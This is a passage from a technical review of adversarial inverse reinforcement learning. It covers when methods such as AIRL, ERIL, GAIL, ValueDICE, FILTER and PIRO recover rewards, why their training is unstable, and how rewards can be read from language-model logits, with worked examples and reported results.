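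Training can still appear to succeed. Suppose the demonstrations follow the expert's long-run behaviour, in which 8/13 of all moves end in B. A learner that moves to B with probability 8/13, or 0.62, from either state then visits and enters each state as often as the expert does. The discriminator can only detect differences in these frequencies, because its score adds a function of the current state to a function of the next one. It therefore outputs 0.5 for every transition, even though the learner moves from A to B with probability 0.62 and the expert does so with probability 0.8. The resulting g rates B 0.94 higher than A, but the expert has no such state-only preference.

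Letting g also depend on the action removes the contradiction but brings back the full ambiguity of shaping, because every h then has a matching g that gives the ideal score. An anchor action with a known reward would resolve this ambiguity, but Kang notes that AIRL would then repeat Hotz and Miller's calculation, which needs only an estimate of the expert's policy.

The ideal score log π_E(a|s) does not depend on which next state occurs, but when transitions are random, the γh(s') term in the discriminator's score does. Suppose γ = 0.5, an action leads to A or B with equal probability, and h(B) is 2.77 higher than h(A). The score is then 1.39 higher when the action leads to B, although it should be the same for both outcomes. So the discriminator cannot be ideal here if h equals the state value.

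Replacing h(s') by its average over next states makes the score consistent, but the reward may still be ambiguous. Suppose there are three states, x, y and z, and two actions available in all of them. One action leads to x or z with equal probability, and the other always leads to y. Adding 1 to the reward in x and subtracting 1 in z doesn't change the average next-state reward of either action, so the expert behaves as before. The expert can never choose x over z, so its behaviour cannot show which it prefers. All three states are linked, so the third condition holds, but the transitions fail Kang's stronger condition for state-only rewards, described earlier.

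Suppose an agent alternates between day states and night states. From a day state it chooses which night state to enter next, and from a night state it chooses which day state. Chains of links connect all day states to one another and all night states to one another, but no chain connects a day state to a night state. We could add any fixed amount to the reward of every day state without changing behaviour, since the agent cannot choose between day and night. If the agent could also stay in its current state, day states would be linked to night states.

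Gaps in the data have a similar effect. If a state occurs only at the start of demonstrations, it never appears as a next state, so the data determine only g − h there, and the reward in that state could be anything. *Discovering Generalizable Spatial Goal Representations via Graph-based Active Reward Learning* (2022), which uses AIRL as its initial stage, warns that the learned reward may not generalise well to states unlike the demonstrated ones.

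**Incomplete convergence.** If the learner has not yet matched the expert, even a perfect discriminator gives the wrong score. Setting its log-odds equal to the log density ratio gives

f(s,a,s') = log π_E(a|s) + ln [ρ_E(s)/ρ_π(s)]

where ρ(s) is how often each policy visits the state. The extra term depends only on the state, so g absorbs it. The next table shows the effect for the expert that moves to B with probability 0.8, if both sources follow their long-run behaviour.

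| Learner's probability of moving to B | g(B) minus g(A) |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.16 |
| 0.7 | 3.31 |
| 0.8 | 2.77 |
| 0.9 | 1.96 |

The learner's policy is fairly close to the expert's at 0.7 and 0.9, but the error in the reward difference is still 19 and 29 per cent.

### The original transfer tests

In 2017, Fu and colleagues tested whether the rewards AIRL learned would still work in a changed environment. They began with small random problems with 16 states and 4 actions, where the agent earned a reward only for acting in one particular state. When g depended only on the state, AIRL recovered the true reward up to a constant, and an agent trained on that reward acted optimally after the researchers replaced the transition probabilities. When g also depended on the action, the agent did only slightly better than chance in the new environment.

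They then moved the wall in a simulated maze so the agent had to pass it on the right instead of the left. Only the state-only version of AIRL consistently reached the goal. The other learned rewards encouraged the agent to take the old route, now blocked. In the last test, they trained on a four-legged "ant" running forwards, then shrank and disabled its two front legs. The scores are averages over five runs.

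| Source of the behaviour on the disabled ant | Score |
|---|---|
| New policy trained on the true reward | 315.5 |
| New policy trained on AIRL's state-only reward | 130.3 |
| New policy trained on the whole-trajectory method's state-only reward | −43.4 |
| New policy trained on the whole-trajectory method's state-action reward | −44.8 |
| GAIL's policy, copied from the intact ant | −58.8 |

With AIRL's reward, the ant learned to turn its body and crawl on its hind legs, while with the alternatives it did not move forwards at all. This is good evidence that the reward contained something about the goal as well as the old gait. But the ant scored only 41 per cent of what it did with the true reward. The design also helped AIRL somewhat, because in these tasks g was a linear function of the state and only h was a neural network. A linear g can absorb little shaping, but it may be too simple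 for other tasks.

Restricting the reward to states can also make imitation worse. With 50 demonstrations and no change of environment, AIRL with a state-action reward performed about as well as GAIL. On Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot, AIRL scored 1,840 with a state-action reward and 892 with a state-only reward.

### Later criticism and repairs

Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite three later studies in which AIRL's rewards transferred poorly. The studies attributed this either to the linking condition, which they considered too idealised, or to gaps in the proof that training recovers the reward. Zhang and colleagues replace the linking condition with a condition on P, the matrix of probabilities of moving between states under the expert's policy. They require the rank of P − I, where I is the identity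 matrix, to be one less than the number of states. They show that randomly drawn matrices almost always satisfy this when there are many states, and conclude that the reinforcement learning algorithm inside AIRL caused the poor transfer.

However, the rank condition does not guarantee recovery. The three-state world above satisfies it, yet we cannot tell from behaviour there whether the expert prefers x or z. The matrix P averages over the expert's actions, so it omits the differences between actions that identify the reward. Real environments also differ from random matrices because most states lead to only a few others. Zhang and colleagues may still be right that the choice of algorithm matters. They report significantly better transfer when the learner uses only data from its current policy while learning the reward, then trains the new policy in the changed environment with an algorithm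 that reuses old data.

When transitions are random, *Enhancing Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Encoding Dynamic Information in Reward Shaping* (2024) learns a model of the environment and uses it to replace h(s') with its estimated average. On simulated robots and Atari games, the method needed much less data than existing methods in random environments and remained competitive in deterministic ones. It is no longer model-free, and errors in the model affect the policy's performance. Kang notes that this change makes the ideal score attainable but does not remove the remaining ambiguity, as the three-state example shows.

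In another variant, *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) lets the reward depend on actions and bases the shaping function on empowerment, a measure of how much influence an agent has over what happens next. This works as a normalisation. Even with deterministic transitions and exact convergence, the method recovers the expert's reward only if the expert's state values equal the empowerment-based function up to a constant, and demonstrations cannot show whether they do.

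### ERIL

AIRL has no separate term for differences in the states that the expert and the learner visit, and it trains the policy separately from h. Uchibe and Doya changed both in a method called entropy-regularised imitation learning, or ERIL, which extends logistic-regression inverse reinforcement learning. It assumes that the expert receives a state-only reward and an entropy bonus with weight 1/κ, and pays a cost with weight 1/η for departing from the learner's current policy π_L. With β = κη/(κ+η), the expert's policy satisfies

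(1/β) ln [π_E(a|s)/π_L(a|s)] = r(s) − (1/κ) ln π_L(a|s) + γ E[V(s')] − V(s)

Letting κ go to infinity removes the entropy bonus and gives logistic-regression inverse reinforcement learning. Removing both the penalty for departing from the learner's policy and the state classifier described below gives AIRL.

Each round of ERIL has four steps.

1. Run the current policy and add its transitions to those from all earlier rounds.
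2. Train a state classifier to tell the expert's states from the learner's.
3. Train a transition classifier whose log-odds are those of the state classifier plus β[r(s) + γV(s') − V(s)] − (β/κ) ln π_L(a|s). Adjust only r and V.
4. Hold r fixed and update Q, V and the policy by reinforcement learning.

Reward learning and policy learning share the network for V, so steps 3 and 4 each start from the values the other improved. They also share κ and η. Reusing old transitions reduces the need for new interaction, but the state classifier then compares the expert with a mixture of past policies.

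As in logistic-regression inverse reinforcement learning, the state classifier removes the extra term that distorts AIRL's reward before convergence. The dependence on a baseline also disappears if the learner eventually matches the expert. The left-hand side of the equation is then zero, which leaves log π_E(a|s) = κ(r(s) + γ E[V(s')] − V(s)). Apart from the scale κ, this is the same decomposition as AIRL's, so recovering the reward requires the same conditions. Step 3 also uses a single sampled next state, so random transitions cause the same problem.

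Sharing the settings has a drawback, because κ describes how random the expert is in reward learning but controls how the learner explores and improves in policy learning. Uchibe and Doya acknowledge this difference and chose the values by trying several for each task.

An experiment on six simulated robots compared ERIL with behaviour cloning, GAIL and three adversarial methods that reuse old data. Of the methods that interact with the simulation, ERIL needed the least interaction on every robot. It was also consistently among the best when there were few demonstrations, though one other method was about as good. With 25 demonstrations, behaviour cloning came close to the expert without any interaction.

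Uchibe and Doya tested ERIL on the ant task with its parts removed one at a time. When the policy step had its own V, learning was slower with only r(s) as the reward, but as fast as full ERIL with the shaped reward r(s) + γV(s') − V(s). The benefit therefore came from giving the learner information about future value, which shaping can also provide. Removing the shared settings from the classifier also slowed learning. Removing the state classifier made no significant difference, probably because the expert and the learner started in similar states.

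The state classifier did matter in a test with a real robot arm. The arm used two cameras and had to reach a metal can while avoiding coloured blocks. Planning software provided the demonstrations, from three starting poses. The learner also started from two other poses, so 8 of its 20 configurations of pose, target and blocks never occurred in the demonstrations. ERIL learned fastest and reached the best final performance, while behaviour cloning did worst. Without the state classifier, ERIL learned quickly at first, but its final performance was lower, about the same as AIRL's.

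Uchibe and Doya also applied ERIL to seven people balancing a long or a short pole, the type of task used in the earlier patent. The recordings did not include the actions, which were the forces people applied, so one version of ERIL left actions out of the classifier and another inferred them from the movements. The version without actions predicted held-out movements better than three other imitation methods, and inferring the actions made predictions worse for the short pole. For the most skilled person, the policy learned for the short pole also predicted movements with the long one well, which suggests similar rewards in both conditions. The short-pole policy did not predict long-pole movements well for another person, who had done poorly with the short pole.

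All these experiments measured success by task performance or the prediction of movements. None compared ERIL's reward with a known true reward, so the evidence that sharing parameters speeds up imitation is much stronger than the evidence that it makes the reward more accurate. The method also assumes that the expert and the learner have the same transition probabilities. This assumption fails when a humanoid robot imitates a person with a different body, and Uchibe and Doya plan to add a third classifier to estimate the difference.

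## Instability and interaction cost of adversarial training

In adversarial training, the discriminator and the policy can each degrade the other's training signal. The learner also needs to interact with the environment, and this interaction is slow in simulation and may be unsafe on a real robot.

### A reward that keeps moving

In state A of the two-state world, the expert switches with probability 0.8 and the learner with probability 0.5, so the log-odds reward is 0.47 for switching and −0.92 for staying. Ignoring later rewards, a learner that fully optimised this reward would always switch. Staying would then occur only in the expert's data, so the reward for staying would grow without limit and the learner would swing to always staying. Small policy steps reduce these swings but don't remove their cause.

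*Hybrid Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ren, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) describes a harder case, in which the agent picks a path through a branching tree and each candidate reward is zero except at one endpoint. Whenever the learner finds the reward, the adversary can move it to a neighbouring endpoint, and the learner has to search the tree again. The expert's path need not be optimal under any of these rewards, since it only has to score higher than the learner's. The learner may therefore go through a series of policies that resemble neither the expert's nor one another.

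Ren and colleagues found signs of this instability in simulated control tasks. During the first 100,000 interactions of a GAIL-style method, the discriminator kept detecting new differences between the expert and the learner, and the gap between their scores widened. The learner's score under the current reward is a poor measure of progress, because the reward changes during training.

### A discriminator that is too strong or too weak

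Early in training, the discriminator easily recognises the learner, so D is close to zero for almost everything the learner does. A tenfold increase in D, from 0.001 to 0.01, then raises GAIL's reward, −ln(1−D), only from 0.001 to 0.010, so the learner gains almost nothing from improving. Near D = 1, small changes have large effects, and the reward rises from 4.6 at D = 0.99 to 6.9 at D = 0.999. According to *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025), an overconfident discriminator can give poor transitions scores near one, which causes reward spikes and unstable policy updates. The survey describes CREDO, a remedy that clips these extreme rewards.

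AIRL's log-odds preserve a difference of 2.3 between D = 0.001 and D = 0.01, but they are unbounded in both directions. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) treats the formula that converts D into a reward as a separate source of instability. It searches automatically for a better formula and judges training by how far the learner's behaviour diverges from the expert's at the end.

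A weak discriminator causes different problems. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that with only one discriminator update per policy update, the discriminator falls behind the policy and gives noisy rewards, and the policy can exploit its errors. The paper's remedy is to update the discriminator several times per policy update, use stored samples from earlier rounds, and clip the rewards.

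Stable training does not guarantee a useful reward. In *KlaskTron-IL* (2026), a benchmark based on a table-top ball game, GAIL trained smoothly for about 5 million steps but played poorly. The discriminator's accuracy stayed between 55 and 60 per cent, and its loss was about 0.68, close to the 0.69 that guessing would give. The discriminator had learned that experts stay close to the ball, since its log-odds fell steadily with distance, but the differences in log-odds were too small to guide the policy well. Accuracy near 50 per cent can therefore mean either that the learner has matched the expert or that the discriminator is too weak to tell them apart.

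### Rewards that favour long or short episodes

GAIL's reward is never negative, so an agent can gain by prolonging an episode whatever the task. The alternative reward, ln D, is never positive, so an agent can gain by ending the episode early. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, traced both biases to the usual practice of giving zero reward after an episode ends.

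In their example, the expert moves from a start state to a middle state and then to a goal that ends the episode. The learner goes back from the middle to the start once before finishing. The move from start to middle makes up half of the moves in both datasets, so D is 1/2 and the reward is ln 2 = 0.69. The move to the goal makes up half of the expert's moves and a quarter of the learner's, so D is 2/3 and the reward is ln 3 = 1.10. The backward move earns no reward. At γ = 0.99, the expert's path has a discounted return of 1.78 and the learner's has 2.44, because the learner collects the reward for the first move twice.

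Their remedy adds an absorbing state after the end of each episode and has the discriminator assign a reward there too. If the discriminator compares discounted frequencies, the expert's path in the example is then worth 70.0 and the detour 69.0. Reaching the goal sooner now yields a higher total reward because the agent spends more time in the absorbing state.

AIRL's log-odds reward can be positive or negative, but it is mostly negative early in training, when the learner is easy to distinguish from the expert. An agent may therefore learn to end episodes quickly instead of imitating the expert.

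In some tasks, the bias alone produces good scores. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends when it falls, the researchers fixed an untrained discriminator's output at 0.5. Without any demonstrations, the agent earned about 1,000 points, roughly a third of the expert's score and more than behaviour cloning earned. When a robot arm had to reach a block quickly, the agent trained with GAIL's reward failed completely even with 600 human demonstrations, while the version with absorbing states soon learned the task. A good score on a task that rewards survival is therefore weak evidence that the discriminator has learned the expert's preferences.

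### Half a million trained agents

In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) trained more than 500,000 agents on ten continuous-control tasks and varied over 50 design choices. They sampled combinations of settings at random because the best value of one setting often depended on another. Each task had 11 demonstrations, with only every 20th step kept. They scored each configuration by its average return under the true reward during training and reported the 95th percentile, which is roughly what one could expect after trying 13 random configurations.

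| Design choice | Finding |
|---|---|
| Absorbing states | Crucial when episode lengths vary; without them, −ln(1−D) did much better than other rewards on tasks that favour long episodes |
| Reward formula | Log-odds best with demonstrations from trained agents, −ln(1−D) best with human ones |
| Reward clipping | Small gains for −ln(1−D), none for log-odds or ln D |
| Discriminator regularisation | Spectral normalisation best overall, with dropout, weight decay and gradient penalties close behind |
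| Reuse of old data | Necessary for learning with few environment steps |
| Expert data in the learner's updates | Very small gains, and harmful on the Humanoid task even at one expert transition per 256 |
| AIRL's log π term | Significantly worse, mainly with a policy algorithm that reuses old data |
| Scaling of observations | Large effects, which could help or hurt depending on the task |

Spectral normalisation and gradient penalties limit how sharply the discriminator's output can change with its input. Orsini and colleagues were surprised that dropout and weight decay, which are standard in supervised learning, worked nearly as well. On the four easiest tasks, agents did very well without any of these regularisers. Without them, the best learning rate for the discriminator was about 10⁻⁶, at least a hundred times lower than the policy's, so slow training can act as a regulariser.

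The results for human demonstrations come from only two tasks, opening a door and hammering a nail. People pause to think and stop when they consider the task done, while the agent had to continue for exactly 200 steps, so it may have been impossible for the agent to match the demonstrations exactly. The divergence behind the log-odds reward becomes infinite if the agent visits a state the expert never visits, while GAIL's has an upper limit. Orsini and colleagues suspect that this limit helps with human data, which also needed more regularisation.

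The study measured policies rather than rewards. AIRL's log π and shaping terms are meant to recover a transferable reward, so the finding that they did not speed up imitation is not evidence against them for that purpose. The researchers also used the true reward to select good configurations, which is impossible for an analyst trying to infer an unknown reward.

### Two kinds of sample efficiency

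Adversarial imitation can require few demonstrations but many environment steps. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues report that GAIL learned most simulated robot tasks from as few as 200 recorded transitions but could take 25 million environment steps. Using a newer policy algorithm reduced this to about 10 million.

A result from econometrics suggests that adversarial estimation can use observed data very efficiently. Economists often fit a model by matching chosen statistics, called moments, of simulated data to those of real data, and a poor choice of moments wastes information. In *An Adversarial Approach to Structural Estimation*, Kaji, Manresa and Pouliot (2020) instead adjust the model until a discriminator can no longer distinguish simulated data from real data. They prove that with a rich enough discriminator and a correct model, this estimator is as precise as any well-behaved estimator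 can be in large samples.

The reason is easiest to see near the solution. If the true parameter is θ₀ and the simulation uses a nearby θ, the ideal log-odds are

ln p(x|θ₀) − ln p(x|θ) ≈ (θ₀ − θ) · ∂ ln p(x|θ)/∂θ

The derivative on the right is the statistic that maximum likelihood uses, so the discriminator finds the most informative moment by itself. A logistic discriminator limited to a fixed list of features still weights them efficiently. Near the solution, its best score exceeds the score from guessing by about ¼ΔᵀV⁻¹Δ, where Δ is the difference in average features between real and simulated data and V is the features' covariance matrix. Minimising this gap amounts to matching moments with the most efficient weights.

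Kaji and colleagues applied the method to saving by the elderly and found that the wish to leave a bequest mattered across the wealth distribution, not only for the rich. Their theoretical result concerns the exact solution of the minimax problem, which adversarial training may not reach. For a dynamic decision model, each trial parameter value also requires solving the model again before simulating from it, which brings back the inner loop.

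### Reusing old data

Discriminator-actor-critic reduces interaction with the environment by training the discriminator and the policy on a replay buffer, which stores transitions from all earlier versions of the learner. In principle, each old transition needs a weight equal to its density ratio between the current policy and the buffer. These ratios are hard to estimate and can make training noisy, so Kostrikov and colleagues omitted the weights. On average, the method needed about a tenth as many environment steps as GAIL.

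Omitting the weights changes the target. Suppose the learner now switches in A with the expert's probability of 0.8, but half of the buffer comes from when it switched with probability 0.5. The average switching probability in the buffer is 0.65, so the log-odds are 0.21 for switching and −0.56 for staying, which leads the learner to switch more often than the expert. Orsini and colleagues nevertheless found that the largest buffers worked best, so this error seems to matter little on standard benchmarks.

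Kostrikov, Nachum and Tompson (2019), in *Imitation Learning via Off-Policy Distribution Matching*, objected that a discriminator trained on old data gives no guarantee of matching the expert. Their method, ValueDICE, removes the learner's data from the objective. It starts from a formula for the KL divergence between the learner's and the expert's occupancies:

−KL(ρ_π‖ρ_E) = min_x { ln E_expert[exp x(s,a)] − E_learner[x(s,a)] }

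The best x is ln(ρ_π/ρ_E) plus a constant. The last term requires fresh data from the learner, so ValueDICE writes x(s,a) as ν(s,a) − γE[ν(s',a')], where a' follows the learner's policy. The last term then reduces to (1−γ)E[ν(s₀,a₀)], much as in IQ-Learn, and the objective can be computed from only demonstrations, starting states and the learner's action probabilities. ν acts as a value function, and the policy improves by favouring actions with low ν, without a separate reinforcement learning algorithm. Like GAIL's reward, the implied reward −x becomes constant once the learner matches the expert.

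The logarithm and exponential in the objective make its estimates biased when training uses small batches or a single next state. Kostrikov, Nachum and Tompson got good results without correcting this, but *Adversarial Imitation Learning via Boosting* (2024) notes that the objective is unbiased only when transitions are deterministic. *SoftDICE for Imitation Learning* (Sun, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) adds that the change of variables relies on an assumption that rarely holds during training. In tests on Half-Cheetah, *Deterministic and Discriminative Imitation (D2-Imitation)* (2021) found that ValueDICE was sensitive to which algorithm had produced the demonstrations and could fail to learn the expert's policy.

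### What explains ValueDICE's gains

ValueDICE had beaten behaviour cloning using demonstrations alone, although in theory no offline method can do substantially better than behaviour cloning in the worst case. Li, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking ValueDice*, traced the difference to regularisation. ValueDICE did poorly without the network regularisation in its original code. With a small amount of weight decay, behaviour cloning also nearly matched the expert from a single trajectory.

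ValueDICE and behaviour cloning are closely related offline because neither has any guidance in states that the demonstrations omit. Li and colleagues proved that at γ = 0, the behaviour cloning policy is one of the optimal solutions of ValueDICE's objective. For positive γ, they proved that if the method minimises the summed absolute differences between occupancies, behaviour cloning is the only optimal solution when there are finitely many states, a fixed horizon and one demonstration.

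When Li and colleagues kept only every 20th step of ten trajectories, ValueDICE failed even though it could interact with the environment, while discriminator-actor-critic still worked. They suspect ValueDICE failed because it lacked a target network, a slowly updated copy of the value function that stabilises training.

Thinning also affects the comparison with behaviour cloning. The standard simulated robots have almost deterministic transitions and similar starting states, so an agent that copies a complete trajectory rarely leaves it. Thinning removes most of the states in the trajectory, which makes behaviour cloning much harder. Ho and Ermon thinned their demonstrations, as did Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, who acknowledge that behaviour cloning is competitive with GAIL when trajectories are complete. The adversarial methods' advantage with few demonstrations therefore depends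 partly on thinning.

### Starting from the expert's states

Swamy and colleagues proved that nested methods need |A|^T interactions in the worst case, because they search for reward across the whole environment. Their remedy starts the learner in a state from the demonstrations, has it take a random action and then follows the current policy to the end of the episode, so the learner only has to find good actions in states that the expert visits. Each round then needs on the order of T³|A|²/ε² interactions to reach an error of ε, up to a logarithmic factor. Doubling T multiplies this number by eight but squares |A|^T, so the worst-case speed-up is exponential.

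This result assumes that the analyst can reset the environment to any demonstrated state, which is possible in most simulators but usually not in the real world. It also assumes that the true reward is among the candidate rewards and the expert's policy is among the candidate policies. The learner gets little practice recovering from its own mistakes, so an average error of ε per step can reduce the total reward by εT², compared with εT for standard methods. FILTER, the practical version, therefore starts some episodes from expert states and others from the usual starting states. Its guaranteed limit on lost reward is the smaller of the two bounds, each with its own training error.

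Swamy and colleagues tested FILTER with 25 demonstrations on simulated walking robots and mazes. On the walking tasks, they sometimes replaced the learner's action with a random one, because behaviour cloning would otherwise have matched the expert. In four of the five environments, FILTER found good policies with significantly fewer interactions than an improved version of GAIL. Starting half of the episodes from expert states worked best for walking, but in the mazes, where exploration is harder, it was best to start all of them from expert states.

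Ren and colleagues removed the need for resets. Their method, HyPE, fits the learner's action values to a mixture of its own transitions and the expert's. They proved that the learner only has to do as well as the expert on average over the sequence of rewards, rather than find the best policy for each one, as long as the reward updates meet a standard condition on their average error. The guarantee is weaker than with resets, but in their continuous-control tests HyPE consistently outperformed FILTER, IQ-Learn and GAIL-style methods.

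This seems to conflict with Orsini and colleagues, who gained little from adding expert data. They suggest that such data help mainly when rewards are rare, whereas a discriminator gives one at every step. *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) raises another objection, which also applies to *Accelerating Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Expert Bootstrapping*. Expert data show the learner a good path but not that the other paths are bad, so the learner may still try them all. *The Virtues of Pessimism* proposes giving low action values to behaviour that leaves the expert's states.

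### A reward that stops moving

*f-IRL* (Ni, Sikchi et al., 2020) keeps the discriminator but trains a separate network r(s) as the reward. It uses the discriminator's estimate of the density ratio only to update that network.

1. Train a softmax policy on the current reward and record its trajectories.
2. Train a discriminator on expert states and learner states, and convert its output into the ratio ρ_E(s)/ρ_π(s).
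3. Update the reward by gradient descent on the divergence between the two state distributions.

For episodes of length T and a policy with temperature τ, the gradient is

(1/(τT)) · Cov( Σ_t h(ρ_E(s_t)/ρ_π(s_t)), Σ_t ∇r(s_t) )

The covariance is over the learner's trajectories, ∇ is the derivative with respect to the network's weights, and h is a decreasing function that depends on the chosen divergence. For KL(ρ_E‖ρ_π), h(u) = −u. Gradient descent therefore raises the reward of states on trajectories where the expert's states are over-represented. When the learner matches the expert, every ratio is 1, so the first sum is the same for all trajectories and the covariance is zero. Training then leaves the reward's values unchanged, whereas GAIL's reward becomes the same everywhere.

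To get this stability, the method has to train a policy for each new reward, as nested algorithms do. The gradient also carries little information when the learner is far from the expert, so Ni and colleagues add expert trajectories to the covariance, which biases it until the learner's behaviour matches the expert's. A state-only reward can equal the expert's reward up to a constant only under the conditions set out for AIRL. On most of four simulated robots, f-IRL produced better policies than the alternatives, while AIRL did badly even after extensive tuning.

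### Limiting each reward update

Chen, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm*, limit how far the reward can move in one update. They compare average rewards in the expert's and the learner's data directly, without a discriminator. Let L(r) be the expert's expected discounted reward under r minus the best attainable value, including the entropy bonus. As in the analysis of IQ-Learn, this equals the log-likelihood of the expert's actions under the softmax policy for r. Evaluating L exactly requires a new policy for each reward, so they use an approximation L_old that keeps the current policy. If no reward changes by more than ε, then

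L(r_new) ≥ L_old(r_new) − Cε

Choosing the reward that maximises the right-hand side guarantees that the likelihood never falls, as long as the policy is exactly optimal for the current reward at each step.

With the constant C that they derive, however, the guarantee has no practical use. Changing rewards by at most ε can raise L_old by at most 2ε/(1−γ), while C is greater than 2|A|/(1−γ)². The penalty always exceeds the gain, so the best choice is to leave the reward unchanged. In the two-state world, the gain is at most 4ε and the penalty is about 400ε. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the theoretical constant is often too large. Their practical algorithm, PIRO, uses a much weaker penalty and adjusts it during training to keep each update near a target size. The theorem does not cover this version, so the evidence for PIRO is experimental.

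The next table shows some of their results, averaged over five runs with one demonstration per task.

| Method | Humanoid | Hopper | Half-Cheetah | Seconds per iteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 5,501 | 3,633 | 12,266 | |
| PIRO | 5,955 | 3,362 | 12,587 | 96–178 |
| Zeng and Garcia's single-loop method | 5,573 | 3,316 | 11,873 | 93–166 |
| Discriminator-actor-critic | 76 | 3,322 | 9,645 | 135–142 |
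| HyPE | 718 | 2,594 | 6,473 | 11–70 |
| GAIL | 508 | 3,536 | 1,299 | 3–14 |
| AIRL | 281 | 14 | 2,251 | 5–8 |
| f-IRL | 470 | 362 | −1 | 16–85 |
| FILTER | 292 | 37 | 0 | 9–41 |

PIRO's learning curves were also steadier than those of most other methods. Zeng and Garcia's method comes close to PIRO without a trust region, so much of PIRO's advantage over adversarial methods probably comes from the objective the two methods share. f-IRL and FILTER scored very low, despite good results in their original papers. Chen and colleagues kept the original settings but standardised batch sizes and training steps, which may have put some methods at a disadvantage.

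PIRO also learned a reward on a simulated lunar lander. After random wind was added, a new policy trained on that reward still landed successfully in most cases. PIRO needs fresh data from the current policy for each reward update, and it can still become unstable if the policy algorithm does.

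## Rewards from language models trained on demonstrations

Interaction is easier for a language model than for a robot, because the environment is only text. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state s is the prompt plus everything written so far, the action a is the next token, and the next state s' is s with that token appended. Sun and van der Schaar (2024), in *Inverse-RLignment*, point out that the developer knows these transitions exactly and lacks only the reward.

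Developers commonly fine-tune a language model on demonstrations, which are prompts paired with good answers from people or a stronger model. Fine-tuning trains the model to predict each token of the demonstrator's answer from the text before it. This is classification with one class for each token in the vocabulary, so it is a form of behaviour cloning.

When a language model appends a token, the current text and the token fully determine the next state, which removes two difficulties described earlier. A single recorded next state gives the exact value of E[V(s')], so squared errors no longer have the double-sampling bias. Transitions are also the same in every task, so a shaping term learned in one task cannot become a false bonus in another. But AIRL's restriction to state-only rewards has little effect here, because the state is the text so far, which contains every earlier action.

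A fine-tuned model can write answers without a reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) notes that an explicit reward model lets developers improve those answers during use, for example by generating several and discarding the poor ones.

### From logits to token rewards

Before choosing a token, the network computes a score for each candidate, called a logit. The softmax of the logits gives the token probabilities. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, read the logits as action values. Fine-tuning maximises the likelihood of the demonstrator's tokens, and so does IQ-Learn without its penalty on rewards, so the same logits solve both problems. With no discounting, the soft Bellman equation then gives each token a reward:

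r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s') = log π(a|s) + V(s) − V(s')

V(s) is the log of the summed exponentials of the logits, and a finished answer has a value of zero. Li, Xu and colleagues call this the endogenous reward. Computing it requires no further training.

Suppose a prompt asks for the capital of France. The model can write "Paris" or "Lyon", and then either stop or add "probably" and stop. The last column shows the rewards after we add 2 to both logits that follow "Paris".

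| Text so far | Next token | Logit | Probability | Reward | Reward after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Paris | 3 | 0.88 | 0.87 | −1.13 |
| Prompt | Lyon | 1 | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Paris | stop | 2 | 0.88 | 2 | 4 |
| Paris | probably | 0 | 0.12 | 0 | 2 |
| Lyon | stop | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Lyon | probably | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

The change leaves every probability the same, so both sets of logits fit the training data equally well. But "Paris" has a higher reward than "Lyon" before the change and a lower one after it. A single token's reward therefore depends partly on the level of the logits, which next-token training does not determine.

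The total for a complete answer is more reliable. Adding up the token rewards cancels every V except the first:

total reward = log π(answer | prompt) + V(prompt)

"Paris" followed by a stop totals 2.87 in both columns, and "Lyon" followed by a stop totals 0.31. The difference of 2.57 is the log of 13, because the model is 13 times as likely to give the first answer. If the demonstrator follows the softmax model without discounting, every reward that fits its behaviour gives the same difference between two complete answers to one prompt, so this comparison doesn't need an anchor action.

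These totals can't reliably be compared across prompts. Adding 5 to both logits for the first token would raise the total of every answer to this prompt by 5 without changing any probability. Filtering answers to many prompts with a fixed threshold would therefore keep or discard some of them for reasons unrelated to quality.

*LC-ERD* (2026), which builds on the endogenous reward, claims that the logits yield the unique reward of smallest size that fits the data. But ordinary next-token training has no term that favours small rewards, so it gives no reason to expect this. Li, Xu and colleagues accept that even perfect knowledge of the demonstrator's policy would not reveal the true reward, and they limit their accuracy claim to comparisons between answers to the same prompt.

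### IQ-Learn on language models

Before this work, Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had applied IQ-Learn to language models with its penalty included. They rewrote the loss for each token as

−log π(a|s) + λ(V(s) + log π(a|s) − γV(s'))²

The first term is the ordinary fine-tuning loss, and the bracket is the reward the model implies. Setting λ to zero gives ordinary fine-tuning. Most of the experiments used the offline version, which does not train a separate policy.

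The researchers fine-tuned T5 models with 250 million to 3 billion parameters, and a small version of PaLM 2, on tasks that included summarisation, translation and school mathematics. IQ-Learn improved task performance slightly and made the answers more varied. GAIL worked on T5 only when it started from a conventionally fine-tuned model, and it was very hard to stabilise on PaLM 2.

Wulfmeier and colleagues tested the rewards by using them to score the models' own answers and comparing the totals with standard measures of quality. They used an online version of IQ-Learn in which a tenth of the training data came from the model.

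| Task | Rank correlation, IQ-Learn | Rank correlation, plain fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Summarisation, three measures | 0.41 to 0.65 | −0.05 to −0.04 |
| Translation, two measures | 0.43 | −0.05 to −0.01 |
| Mathematics, two measures | 0.17 | −0.02 to 0.04 |

The comparison with plain fine-tuning may be weaker evidence against likelihood than it seems. The correlations are computed over whole validation sets, so they mix answers to different prompts, and plain fine-tuning leaves the reward level for each prompt undetermined, while the squared penalty sets it. The model's own answers also helped by giving the method examples of weaker text, and the researchers found them important for consistent correlations. They did not train a new model on the rewards or use the rewards to score another model's answers.

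### Tests of the endogenous reward

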